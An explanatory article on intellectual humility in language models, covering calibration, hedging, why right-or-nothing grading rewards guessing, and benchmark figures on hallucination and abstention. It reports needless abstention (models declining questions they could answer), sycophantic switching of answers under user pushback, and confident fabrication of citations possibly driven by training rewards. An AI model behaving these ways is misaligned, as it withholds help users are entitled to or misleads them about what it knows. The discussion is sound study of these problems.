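# Training Intellectual Humility in Language Models, and Its Tension with Helpfulness

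## What would it mean for a language model to be intellectually humble?

A large language model is a computer program trained on a vast body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. They answer questions fluently whether or not they have the relevant facts, and they sometimes hallucinate, which means they present plausible false statements as fact. In philosophy and psychology, intellectual humility means being aware of one's intellectual limits and acting appropriately in light of them. It is hard to establish what a model is aware of, so researchers judge it by its behaviour. By this standard, a model is humble when it describes the limits of its knowledge accurately and acts accordingly, whether by answering, qualifying its answer, checking facts, asking questions or declining. Developers want assistants to be both humble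 and helpful, and these aims can conflict.

Suppose a user asks what year Marie Curie won her second Nobel Prize. The right answer is 1911. How humble a reply is depends on how reliably the model answers questions of this sort. The table compares five possible replies for a model that gets 95 in 100 such questions right and one that gets 40 in 100 right.

| Reply | Model right 95 times in 100 | Model right 40 times in 100 |
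|---|---|---|
| "1908." | A rare slip; the confidence was reasonable | Wrong and overconfident |
| "I think it was 1908, but I'm not sure." | Wrong, with more doubt than the record warrants | Wrong, with fitting doubt |
| "1911." | Right, with fitting confidence | Right by luck, and overconfident |
| "I think it was 1911, but I'm not sure." | Right, with needless doubt | Right, with fitting doubt |
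| "I don't know." | Almost certainly throws away a right answer | Avoids a probable error, but loses a right answer 40 times in 100 |

So humility can fail in two directions. A model can express more confidence than its rate of right answers supports, which is overconfidence, or it can express less. For the user these failures come down to two kinds of error. One is the wrong answer. The other is the needless abstention, where the model declines a question that it would have answered correctly. (Abstention here means declining for lack of knowledge. Declining to help build a weapon is a safety refusal, a separate matter.)

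Needless abstention is easy to overlook because the right answer the model could have given never appears. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, a 2026 paper, measures it with two rounds of questions. The models answer in the first round and may abstain in the second. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, abstained on 85% of the questions it had got wrong but also on 65% of those it had got right, so the first figure alone is not good evidence of humility. Qwen 3 235B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, abstained far less often, on 13% of the questions it had got wrong and 7% of those it had got right.

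### The human trait

In *Intellectual Humility*, an influential philosophical account, Whitcomb, Battaly and colleagues (2015) argue that humility consists in paying proper attention to one's intellectual limitations and "owning" them. To own a limitation is to believe that one has it, admit it when appropriate, care about it, and regret it without hostility towards whoever points it out.

They reach this view partly by rejecting the simpler idea that humility is just having correct beliefs about how well supported one's beliefs are. Their counterexample is a man who knows that his opinions on current affairs are unsupported but still holds forth about politics and economics. His self-assessment is accurate, but he isn't humble. Similarly, a model's accurate internal estimate of doubt is worth little if the model still answers without expressing that doubt.

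Whitcomb and colleagues place humility between arrogance, in which a person barely notices his limitations, and servility, in which he notices little else. One of their examples is a student who keeps quiet in class because she wrongly thinks she has nothing to offer. They attribute her silence to a failure to own her strengths, not to extra humility. The closest equivalent in a language model is needless abstention.

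Psychologists have wanted something they can measure. *The Development and Validation of the Comprehensive Intellectual Humility Scale* (Krumrei-Mancuso and Rouse, 2016) defines intellectual humility as "a non-threatening awareness of one's intellectual fallibility" and presents a 22-item questionnaire based on that definition. Its four groups of items cover keeping one's ego out of one's opinions, openness to revising them, respect for other people's views, and lack of overconfidence. Krumrei-Mancuso's encyclopedia entry *Intellectual Humility* (2025) defines it more narrowly, as awareness of and appropriate attention to one's intellectual limitations, which is close to the philosophers' account. She writes that nearly all definitions include awareness of fallibility, but that researchers still disagree about what else belongs.

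Of the disputed parts of intellectual humility, openness to correction matters most for language models. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (Mahjabin and Baten, 2026) includes it, defining humility as the recognition that one's beliefs may be fallible and revisable. Whitcomb and colleagues leave it out. They expect humble people to revise their beliefs more readily when they meet contrary evidence, but they treat this as a likely effect of humility and hold that a person can be humble without being open-minded, or the reverse. The philosopher Allan Hazlett separates the two more sharply. On his view, as *Development and validation of a multi-dimensional measure of intellectual humility* recounts it, if two equally well-informed people predict different winners of an election, the humble response is for each to give up the belief that their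 own prediction is the correct one, though they can keep the prediction itself.

The narrower reading seems safer for models. An assistant that drops its answer whenever a user objects would look very open to revision, but that would not show whether its confidence matches its knowledge. Krumrei-Mancuso and Rouse include openness in humility, but they add that humility does not mean yielding too quickly. Willingness to revise is a sign of humility when good reasons prompt it.

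### Four behaviours that can come apart

Discussions of humble AI tend to conflate four traits, though a model can have any of them without the others. *Calibration* means that a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right, so 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be correct. *Abstention* is declining to answer because the model lacks the knowledge. *Hedging* is giving an answer but weakening it with wording such as "I'm not sure, but". *Willingness to revise* means changing an answer when new evidence or argument warrants it.

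In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026) tested 14 models on 3,000 questions about invented people and places, events after the model's training data ended, very obscure facts, and documents from which the researchers had removed the answer. They measured restraint as the share of questions on which a model abstained or hedged. They measured calibration, for unhedged answers only, as one minus the average gap between stated confidence and actual success.

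GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, had the second-best calibration score in the group (0.63) and the second-lowest restraint (0.28). Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, had the highest restraint (0.86) and a slightly worse calibration score (0.58). Neither is well calibrated, since even a score of 0.63 leaves an average gap of 37 points. The two models differed threefold in restraint despite their similar calibration, but that difference may be too large. Two people labelled a sample of 560 responses by hand, and comparing their labels with the automatic ones showed that the automatic labels exaggerate how far models differ in restraint.

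**Calibration and useful hedging.** A model that attaches 60% confidence to every answer, and is right 60% of the time, is perfectly calibrated. But *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) points out that such a model's confidence doesn't help identify the wrong answers. The model lacks discrimination, the ability to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. Similarly, if a model begins every reply with "I'm not sure, but", readers can't use the phrase to judge which replies are less reliable.

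**Stated doubt and abstention.** *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) told models that they would earn 1 point for a right answer and 0 for abstaining, and lose between 0.1 and 100 points for a wrong answer. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, the small OpenAI model GPT-5-nano stated an average confidence of 51% when the deduction was 10 points or more. At even odds and a deduction of 10, answering loses 4.5 points on average (0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 10), so the model should have declined most of the time. The models in the study answered almost everything regardless, and GPT-5-nano's choices agreed with its own stated confidence in only 19% of cases. GPT-5-nano therefore stated doubt without abstaining, but its confidence was also off by 48 percentage points on average, so it is a poor example of a well-calibrated model failing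 to act on its confidence.

A model can revise its answers without being humble in other ways. In the Marie Curie example, suppose the assistant replies "1911" without a hedge, the user objects that it was 1908, and the assistant apologises and switches. It showed no doubt beforehand and had no reason to change its answer. This is sycophancy, telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy, and it needs a separate explanation.

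A model can also notice contrary evidence without telling the user. Sun, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Accurate but Not Humble*, studied agents, which are models that search, run code and work through a task in many steps. They checked whether an agent identified a conflict in its evidence, tried to resolve it with a further tool call, and told the user about any remaining doubt. Some of the more accurate agents identified conflicts but then gave wrong final answers without mentioning any doubt, so a user who read only the last message would not learn of the problem.

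The four behaviours can still be related. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that, in all four models studied, the confidence rating a model stated and a confidence measure derived from the probabilities it gave its answers each helped to predict when it would abstain. This does not settle whether the four behaviours form a single trait.

### How developers make an assistant

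Developers build an assistant in stages, and each stage can change how the assistant handles what it doesn't know. Companies order these stages differently and often mix or repeat the later ones.

1. **Pretraining.** The model processes an enormous quantity of text, and an algorithm adjusts it to predict each next piece of a word from what came before. This is where most of its factual knowledge comes from, along with its sense of how people write. An encyclopedia gives the year of a prize without hedging because its author looked the year up. A model that reproduces the style has looked up nothing.
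2. **Fine-tuning on examples.** People, or other models, write sample replies to sample requests, and further training makes the model imitate them. This turns a program that continues text into one that answers questions. Examples of "I don't know" can go in here, but whoever writes them has to work out which questions this particular model can't answer. The writer's own ignorance is no guide.
3. **Preference training.** Raters compare two replies to the same request and choose the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns from many such choices to give any reply a score, and training then pushes the assistant towards replies that score well. Some developers use an AI model in place of the human raters. If the raters prefer a confident tone, the assistant will drift towards one.
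4. **Reinforcement learning on answers that can be checked.** For mathematics, programming and some factual questions, software can compare the model's answer with a known solution. The model makes many attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to the right ones. In the plainest version a right answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0, so "I don't know" earns exactly what a wrong guess does. Developers can change this. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) describes a version that pays the model something for "I don't know".

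### Where helpfulness comes in

As AI companies and their raters use the term, helpfulness is roughly how well a reply does what the user asked, fits the user's evident purpose, and gives the user something to act on. Companies usually list honesty as a separate aim. But raters comparing two replies often have to make one overall choice that covers both aims, and when they can't easily check the facts, a specific answer has an advantage over an admission of ignorance. According to *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026), Ulmer and colleagues found in 2025 that models tend to prioritize helpfulness and decisiveness over expressing uncertainty, and so hedge little.

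A model that abstains gives the user nothing to use, but a false answer may do harm, and how much depends on the setting. Şenol and colleagues contrast a medical model that reports having no reliable information about a drug interaction with one that invents a dose and states 80% confidence in it. They make a similar point about a legal assistant that cites a nonexistent statute. In a pub quiz, guessing is better than abstaining because a wrong answer carries no penalty and a blank one can't score.

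If a model could tell its right answers from its wrong ones, it could withhold only the wrong ones, and humility would not conflict with helpfulness. Yona and colleagues think current models are far from this. They simulated a well-calibrated model that gets 25% of its answers wrong. To bring the errors down to 5% by abstaining, the model has to give up 52% of its right answers. Out of 1,000 questions, it would withhold about 390 of the 750 answers it would have got right. The researchers call this loss the "utility tax".

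The tax depends on discrimination, which is how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. The usual measure is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The simulated model scores 0.71, and published results on factual questions mostly lie between 0.70 and 0.85. At 0.85 the tax is still about 28%, and it falls below 5% only at about 0.95 or above. These tax figures come from a simulation with a strict error target, and a developer who tolerated more errors would lose fewer answers.

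Yona and colleagues propose avoiding the choice by having the model keep answering but hedge when it is in doubt. A hedged answer gives the user a candidate to check, and an appropriately hedged error does less damage than one presented as fact. But the user has to notice the hedge and be able to check the answer. Hedging also can't help with errors that the model makes with full confidence. If a model wrongly answers "1908" every time it is asked, it has no doubt to express, and only better knowledge will fix the mistake.

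## Why does ordinary grading reward a guess over "I don't know"?

Most tests of language models award 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so a model can gain a point by guessing but not by admitting ignorance. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), researchers at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, base a widely discussed explanation of hallucination on this fact in their *Nature* paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. They argue that pretraining produces a model that invents facts it has seen too rarely to learn, and that later training could correct this, but developers compare models using tests that favour guessing.

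### What pretraining leaves behind

The first step ties writing to judging. A model that wrote only true statements would in effect be able to tell true from false, so a model that can't tell them apart should write some false ones. To make this exact, Kalai and colleagues imagine a test in which half the items are valid texts from the same source as the training data and half are plausible errors picked at random. Any language model can act as the judge. One looks up the probability that the model gives each text and counts the text as valid if that probability is above 1/E, where E is the number of plausible errors. With V as the number of valid texts, they prove that

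error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in judging − V/E − δ.

The last term, δ, measures a kind of miscalibration. It is the gap between how often the model writes texts to which it assigns a probability above the cut-off and how often those texts occur in the source of its training data. It does not measure the confidence that the model states to a user.

To see where the factor of 2 comes from, suppose the judge passes a false text. Each false text makes up 1/(2E) of the test, but the judge passes it only if the model writes it with a probability above 1/E, which is more than twice as often. The judge can also fail a valid text because the model gives it a low probability. A calibrated model writes low-probability texts about as often as they occur in the training source. The valid ones account for at most V/E of everything the model writes, so the rest of its low-probability texts are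 false.

A model that always replied "I don't know" would make no errors, but this doesn't contradict the bound, because its δ would be large. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero, because whenever δ is above zero, rescaling the model's probabilities would improve its predictions. The bound is therefore informative for models fresh from pretraining. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a short talk on the work, Vempala adds that later training could in principle eliminate hallucination. He cites OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4, which was well calibrated after pretraining and became less so as later training reduced its hallucinations.

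A model can learn spelling because it follows rules, but birthdays are arbitrary, so errors are more likely there. Kalai and colleagues show that for arbitrary facts, the hallucination rate after pretraining is at least about the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of the birthday facts in the data appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

The link between "seen once" and "wrong" comes from an estimate Alan Turing devised. If a birdwatcher has made 100 sightings, and 20 are of species seen only once, about one in five of the next sightings will probably be of a species not yet on the list. Similarly, the share of birthdays that appear once in the training data estimates how often the model will face a person whose birthday it never saw. Kalai and colleagues complete the proof by imagining that someone picks the unseen birthdays only after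 training has ended. This changes nothing for the model, which had no information about them anyway, and shows that it can do no better than chance.

The exact bound subtracts some correction terms. For birthdays, which have 364 wrong dates per person, these total about one percentage point (leaving δ aside) with a billion training examples and about 12 points with a million. Adding "I don't know" to the training text doesn't remove the problem, since the theorem already allows for it. The bound can nearly be reached, because a calibrated learner that memorises every fact it sees and picks at random for the others has an error rate close to it.

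Capital cities appear many times in the data, and models rarely get them wrong. Most published books and articles also appear many times, on web pages and in other works' references, yet models are notorious for inventing citations. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. That may well be right, but then the birthday argument explains only part of hallucination.

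### Why a guess never loses

Later training could teach a model to say "I don't know" when someone asks for a stranger's birthday. The second step of the argument is that this earns no points under grading that gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. Let p be the probability that the model's best answer is right. Answering earns p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p on average, and abstaining earns 0. A guess therefore never scores below an abstention, and it scores higher on average whenever p is above zero.

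Kalai and colleagues prove that some answer always scores better on average than abstaining, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answer keys. Every possible key marks at least one answer as right, so the probabilities of being right, summed over all the possible answers, come to at least 1, and at least one of them must be above zero. A model that guesses a birthday for each of 3,650 strangers would score about 10 points on average and make about 3,640 false statements, while a model that abstains every time would score zero.

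An error penalty changes this. Suppose a wrong answer costs L points. Answering now earns p − (1 − p)L on average, which is above zero when p(1 + L) > L. So the model should answer only when

p > L/(1 + L).

The right-hand side is the confidence threshold, t. The table lists t for four penalties, along with the average score of a model that is 60% confident in its answer.

| Error penalty L | Confidence threshold t | Average score from answering at 60% confidence | Better choice at 60% |
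|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.6 | Answer |
| 1 | 50% | 0.2 | Answer |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 | Abstain |
| 9 | 90% | −3.0 | Abstain |

Examiners have long used such penalties with people. *Paper close reading*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, notes that the American SAT used to deduct a quarter of a point for a wrong answer to a question with five options. Under that rule, answering raised a student's score on average only if the chance of being right was above 20%. A blind guess had exactly a 20% chance, so it gained nothing on average, but a student who could rule out even one option did better on average by guessing.

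No single penalty for wrong answers suits every question. Kalai and colleagues note that an invented acronym does less harm than a wrong capacity limit for an elevator. They propose stating the penalty in the question itself, an approach they call an open rubric.

### Two models on one test

Results from two OpenAI models show how much the choice of penalty matters. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares o4-mini with the newer GPT-5-mini, which it calls gpt-5-thinking-mini, on the short factual questions of SimpleQA. Kalai and colleagues later reran both models with default settings. The table gives both sets of results in percent, and the last column applies a penalty of 1.

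| Results | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Points per 100 questions when L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5-mini | 22 | 26 | 52 | −4 |
| OpenAI, o4-mini | 24 | 75 | 1 | −51 |
| Kalai and colleagues, GPT-5-mini | 16.0 | 20.8 | 63.2 | −4.8 |
| Kalai and colleagues, o4-mini | 20.6 | 76.8 | 2.6 | −56.2 |

o4-mini has the higher accuracy in both sets of figures. The ranking flips at the penalty L where the two models' scores are equal. With OpenAI's figures, 22 − 26L = 24 − 75L, so 49L = 2 and L is about 0.04. With the later figures, 16.0 − 20.8L = 20.6 − 76.8L, so L is about 0.08. Anyone who thinks an answer with a 10% chance of being right isn't worth giving is applying a penalty of at least 0.11, and should therefore prefer GPT-5-mini. At a penalty of 1, both models score below zero, which is less than they would score by answering "I don't know" to every question.

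GPT-5-mini had trailed o4-mini because it abstained, not because it knew less. Kalai and colleagues also ran the test with a prompt that told the models that only right answers earned credit and that they should guess if unsure. GPT-5-mini then abstained on only 1.5% of questions and got 21.8% right and 76.7% wrong, while o4-mini got 20.2% right.

Telling GPT-5-mini to guess produced about 62 more answers per 100 questions, about 6 of them right and 56 wrong. If its other answers stayed much the same, it was right on about 9% of the questions it would have declined, compared with 43% of those it had chosen to answer. Most of its abstentions therefore avoided a wrong answer, but ordinary grading counted all of them as failures.

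### What the popular tests reward

To find out how common this grading is, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) examined four well-known leaderboards in mid-2025. HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard combine existing tests, while SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam are each a single test with its own leaderboard. The four use ten different tests in total, and *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, the preprint of the *Nature* paper, tabulates how each test grades "I don't know".

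Nine of the ten benchmarks give no credit for "I don't know." They include multiple-choice exams such as GPQA and MMLU-Pro, two sets of competition math problems, and SWE-bench, which grades a model's repairs to real software as pass or fail. The exception is WildBench, in which a language model grades replies to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. Under its instructions, a reply that doesn't help the user meaningfully gets 3 or 4, while a fair reply with problems such as factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6, so an honest "I don't know" may still score below a partly false answer.

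Several of these tests use a language model as the grader. These graders sometimes mark long wrong answers as right, which rewards bluffing even more.

Ten tests are a small sample, and the researchers picked the leaderboards for their influence. HELM as a whole contains hundreds of tests, and some of them accept "I don't know" as the right answer. The nine zeros also may not all matter equally. IFEval checks whether a model obeys instructions such as avoiding commas, where ignorance rarely comes up. The survey is good evidence that the headline scores of 2025 gave no credit for abstaining, but it can't show how much those scores led models to bluff.

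### Is hallucination inevitable anyway?

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, blame guessing on the transformer, the design behind most current language models, rather than on incentives. They argue that a transformer always produces a next piece of text, and that its probabilities reflect how common a pattern is, not whether the model knows something. In their view, even if a test rewarded abstaining, the model would have no basis for deciding when to abstain. They propose an outside checker that compares each claim with a structured database and forces the model to abstain if the claim fails. They report that it prevented all false answers in their experiments, but such a checker can only verify claims that its database covers.

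OpenAI answers the claim that hallucinations are inevitable by saying that models can abstain when uncertain. This seems right, since a model can write "I don't know" as it can any other text, but it is harder for a model to abstain on the right questions. The GPT-5-mini figures suggest that it partly can. It was correct about five times as often on the questions it chose to answer as on those it declined, which would not happen if it had no basis for choosing.

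Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) raise a more mathematical objection in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*. They list guess-friendly benchmarks as one of several sources of hallucination, but argue that no computable model could avoid it entirely. Their main proof pairs each possible model with a question and defines the true answer to that question as something other than the model's output. Every model is then wrong at least once. But in this proof a model that replies "I don't know" also counts as hallucinating, because its reply differs from the true answer. The proof therefore only shows that no model can answer everything correctly. Kalai and colleagues give a simple counterexample to the claim that every model must hallucinate. A program with a calculator and a fixed list of answers, which says "I don't know" to everything else, never hallucinates, though it would be of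 little use as an assistant.

Yona and colleagues argue that models are poor at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, so a model that abstains to avoid errors also withholds correct answers. Developers are often unwilling to accept this loss of utility. The paper also cites work that trained models to confess their own misbehaviour. The models learned to confess intentional violations but not hallucinations, perhaps because a model can't report an error it has no sign of.

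This explanation and the one about grading can both be true. Better grading wouldn't by itself improve discrimination, and under 1-or-0 grading even a model with perfect discrimination would gain nothing by abstaining.

### How strongly do test scores shape a model?

The argument is weakest where it links leaderboards to model behaviour. Training does not usually optimise benchmark scores, and OpenAI concedes that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". Kalai and colleagues describe an indirect influence, in which developers use scores to choose data, architectures and algorithms, and to decide which models to release. A method that reduces hallucination but lowers accuracy is therefore hard to get adopted.

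They tested a method of this kind on four leading models, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they didn't. Accuracy fell for all four. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 49% to 42%, but its wrong answers fell from about 44% to 14%, so it avoided roughly four errors for every right answer it lost. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the method, even though all four models scored better with it when each error lost them a point.

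The experiment shows what the incentive is, but it is less clear whether developers follow it. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it scored slightly below the older o4-mini on SimpleQA accuracy. Kalai and colleagues mention that Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 uses a "net score" that deducts a point for each error. So at least two large developers consider more than accuracy.

*Paper close reading* asks why the leading closed models hallucinate less even as their scores climb, if developers train models to do well on benchmarks that reward guessing. The post tries one of the preprint's examples, a question about Kalai's birthday, on newer models. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 both answered that they didn't know. DeepSeek's default chat model invented a date three times in a row, but answered that it didn't know once the prompt offered that option. The post also asks why a developer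 couldn't train a model to guess only on multiple-choice tests.

Kalai and colleagues accept that hallucination rates have fallen substantially. They claim that accuracy-based scores slow this progress, which is hard to test because nobody knows how fast the rates would have fallen under different scoring. They also argue for changing the main tests instead of adding new ones for hallucination, saying that a few such tests count for little against hundreds that reward guessing. The post's author doubts this. Neither side has an experiment that compares the two approaches.

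Grading can also affect behaviour directly. In the simplest reinforcement learning on checkable answers, the 1-or-0 score is itself the reward, so training favours a guess over "I don't know" regardless of leaderboards. The survey of benchmarks doesn't address how much of today's hallucination comes from such training.

In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) looked for signs of an incentive in finished models. He points out that Kalai and colleagues name both lack of knowledge and bad incentives as causes but don't separate the two by experiment. He put 900 questions on law, science and medicine to twelve saved versions of openly available models, some taken right after pretraining and others from later stages. The questions called for well-known sources, obscure ones, or ones that don't exist. The rate of fabricated citations rose from 4.8% before later training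 to 56.7% after it, though the automatic judge sometimes failed to confirm real works, so the true rates may be lower. Asking for citations sharply increased fabrication in the later versions, but not in the three original pretrained ones.

This fits the idea that later training rewards answers that look well supported. But Naboulsi had predicted, before collecting any data, that the increase would be largest where fabrication is most tempting, and it wasn't. Later training may instead simply teach models to supply whatever the user requests, which here was citations. Naboulsi writes that an experimenter would have to change the reward during training to show that it is responsible.

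## How often do current models guess, and how many answers do they lose by declining?

Some tests deduct points for errors. AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, is useful for comparing current models. The company updates the rankings as new models appear and reports wrong answers separately from abstentions.

### How the test works

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering. An automated agent wrote the questions from authoritative sources, then reworded or dropped those that were ambiguous or too easy. The models have no search tool. The prompt states that they should answer only if they are confident and that abstaining is better than giving a wrong answer.

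Another language model sorts the replies into four groups. One question asks for the heat content of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The grader marks "24.8" as correct, "25" as partly correct, "28.0" as incorrect, and a reply that the model can't be certain without checking a source as not attempted. Only replies that give no answer go in this last group, so "probably 28.0" is marked incorrect, just as "28.0" is. The test therefore measures abstention but doesn't reward appropriate hedging.

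The main result is a net score, the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered incorrectly. This is an error penalty of 1, so answering is worthwhile only when a model is more than 50% confident. A model that declined every question would score 0. Jackson and colleagues point out that it would have ranked fourth out of the 36 models they tested in 2025, because only three scored above zero. The best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8.

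The test also reports a hallucination rate, which is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partly correct answers and abstentions. A rate of 70% means that the model gave a wrong answer in 70% of the cases where it failed to give the right one, not that 70% of all its answers were false.

The hallucination rate can change a lot between models that otherwise score about the same. On the older question set, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a hallucination rate of 63.6% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 72.6% for its successor, Claude Fable 5.1, while accuracy rose from 65.4% to 67.2%. By these figures, Fable 5 got about 22.0% of all questions wrong and Fable 5.1 about 23.8%. The newer model therefore gave about two more right answers and two more wrong ones per 100 questions, so the net score stayed level while the hallucination rate rose by nine points.

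The rate even gets worse when a model correctly answers a question it used to decline, because the same number of wrong answers is divided by fewer non-correct responses.

### Two models compared

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis replaced the question set. According to its methodology page, *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the new version has 3,000 private questions. It leaves out questions that most models had learned to answer, so scores on it tend to be lower.

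On 1 November 2026 the leaderboard for Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* had Google's Gemini 4 Carbon in first place with a net score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, but a net score of 46. The other shares follow by arithmetic. Fable 5.1's net score is 22 points below its accuracy, so it got 22% of the questions wrong, which leaves 10%. For Carbon, let c be the percentage correct. The percentage wrong is then 0.11 × (100 − c), and the net score gives

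c − 0.11 × (100 − c) = 54,

so c is about 59. About 5% of its answers were wrong, and 37% of the questions remain.

| Measure | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 68% | 59% (derived) |
| Wrong | 22% (derived) | 5% (derived) |
| Unanswered or partly correct | 10% (derived) | 37% (derived) |
| Hallucination rate | 69% (derived) | 11% |
| Chance that a definite answer is wrong | 24% (derived) | 7% (derived) |
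| Net score (error penalty of 1) | 46 | 54 |
| Score with an error penalty of 3 | 2 (derived) | 45 (derived) |

Carbon's shares add up to 101 because of rounding. The third row includes partly correct answers, which are probably few. On the older question set, Fable 5.1 attempted 93.4% of the questions, and its right and wrong answers totaled about 91%, so about 2% were partly correct. Fable 5.1's results may include some answers from other Claude models, since Anthropic's service passes requests to them when it flags a safety concern.

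Which model is better depends on how much harm an error does. Their scores are equal when 68 − 22L = 58.6 − 4.6L, which gives an error penalty L of about 0.54. The published figures are rounded, so the true value could be between about 0.48 and 0.60. Fable 5.1 is better if a wrong answer does less than about half as much harm as a right answer does good. That might be true for someone who collects possible leads and checks each one, but it usually isn't for someone who intends to act on the answer.

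Per 100 questions, Fable 5.1 gives about 27 more definite answers than Carbon, of which about 9 are right and 17 or 18 are wrong. A user who would rather have these extra answers than none is accepting answers that are right about 35% of the time.

Both models had the same instruction to abstain unless confident, but it didn't state the penalty for a wrong answer. A model that answers at 35% confidence and one that waits for 80% could both be following it. The results therefore show how each model behaves under a vague instruction. Stating the penalty in the question, as Kalai and colleagues propose, would show whether the models can adjust their confidence thresholds to match.

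### Newer models and the trend

Developers have released several models since then. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives hallucination rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. Only Claude Fable 5.2 was more accurate than Astra. If Astra gets about two thirds of the questions right, a rate of 59% means it gets about 20% wrong, which would make it closer to Fable 5.1 than to Carbon. Google released Gemini 4 Neon the next day, but Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) covers other tests and gives no hallucination rate.

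Models can answer many more questions correctly than they could a year earlier, but not all of them have become more likely to decline. Google's models changed most. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports that Gemini 3 Pro led the test in November 2025 with a net score of 13, despite a hallucination rate of 88%. Carbon's 11% rate was measured on different questions, but that is unlikely to explain such a large drop. Carbon's accuracy is also slightly higher than Gemini 3 Pro's was, so Google reduced guessing without lowering overall accuracy.

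Anthropic's models moved the other way. In November 2025 they had the three lowest hallucination rates. In 2026, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*, Claude Opus 5 answered more often when uncertain than Opus 4.8 had, and its hallucination rate rose by 14 points to 50%. But it also scored 7 points higher on the test. A model that learns more facts can guess somewhat more often and still get a higher net score.

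Developers now have some incentive to reduce guessing, because AA-Omniscience makes up 15% of the Intelligence Index, a general ranking of models (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Accuracy counts for 10% of the index and one minus the hallucination rate for 5%. On the shares derived above, Carbon earns about 10.3 index points from the test and Fable 5.1 about 8.4, because Carbon's lower hallucination rate more than makes up for its lower accuracy.

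However, the formula can lower a model's score when it correctly answers questions it used to decline. Suppose that, out of every 100 questions, Fable 5.1 correctly answered one more that it now declines. It would gain 0.10 index points for accuracy but lose about 0.11 because its hallucination rate would rise from 69% to 71%. A developer therefore gains nothing on this index by reducing such a model's needless caution. The net score would rise by a full point.

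### What declining costs

Carbon left about 37 questions in 100 unanswered or only partly answered. This figure doesn't measure how many right answers it lost, because the model gets each AA-Omniscience question only once, and there is no record of what it would have answered if pressed.

As a rough illustration, suppose Carbon could match Fable 5.1's accuracy if it always guessed. It would then gain about 9 right answers from the 37 questions, but also give as many as 28 more wrong ones. By abstaining, it would lose about one right answer for every three errors it avoided. Whether Carbon could match that accuracy is unknown, so the true loss could be well above or below this.

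A model with a very low hallucination rate can still lose many right answers by declining. Gemini 4 Argon, an earlier Google model, had the lowest rate on the November leaderboard, at 4%. Its net score wasn't in the top three, so it was at most 46, and its accuracy can't have been much above 48%. Argon therefore failed to give a full answer to about half the questions or more. Per 100 questions, it made at most two or three fewer errors than Carbon and gave at least about nine fewer right answers. Some of the gap in right answers may be because Carbon knew more, not because Argon was more cautious.

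A model can also get a low rate without knowing much. In early September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model, had the lowest rate on the older question set of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard, at 1%. Claude 4.5 Haiku had one of the lowest rates in the original 2025 results, 26%, but it got only 16% of the questions right. That works out to wrong answers on about 22% of the questions, more than it got right.

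*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a set of hallucination tests, measures excessive caution more directly. It includes questions about facts that the model should have seen in training, and counts how many of these the model declines. One of Meta's Llama 3.1 models had a low hallucination rate but declined 56.77% of these questions. Some of the abstentions were sensible, since models forget or never properly learn much of their training data, but they would still have left a user without an answer.

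Llama 3.1 dates from 2024, so the result may not apply to current models. It still shows why a hallucination rate should be reported alongside how many correct answers the model lost by declining. The best way to measure that loss would be to ask the declined questions again and require an answer. Kalai and colleagues did much the same with GPT-5-mini and found that it lost few correct answers by declining.

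### When the model can search

These results come from hard questions that models had to answer from memory. Jackson and colleagues selected questions that leading models found difficult, so a 22% error rate on their test doesn't estimate how often an assistant misleads its users. Most people ask easier questions, but most also don't tell the assistant that abstaining is better than being wrong, and a model may guess more without that instruction.

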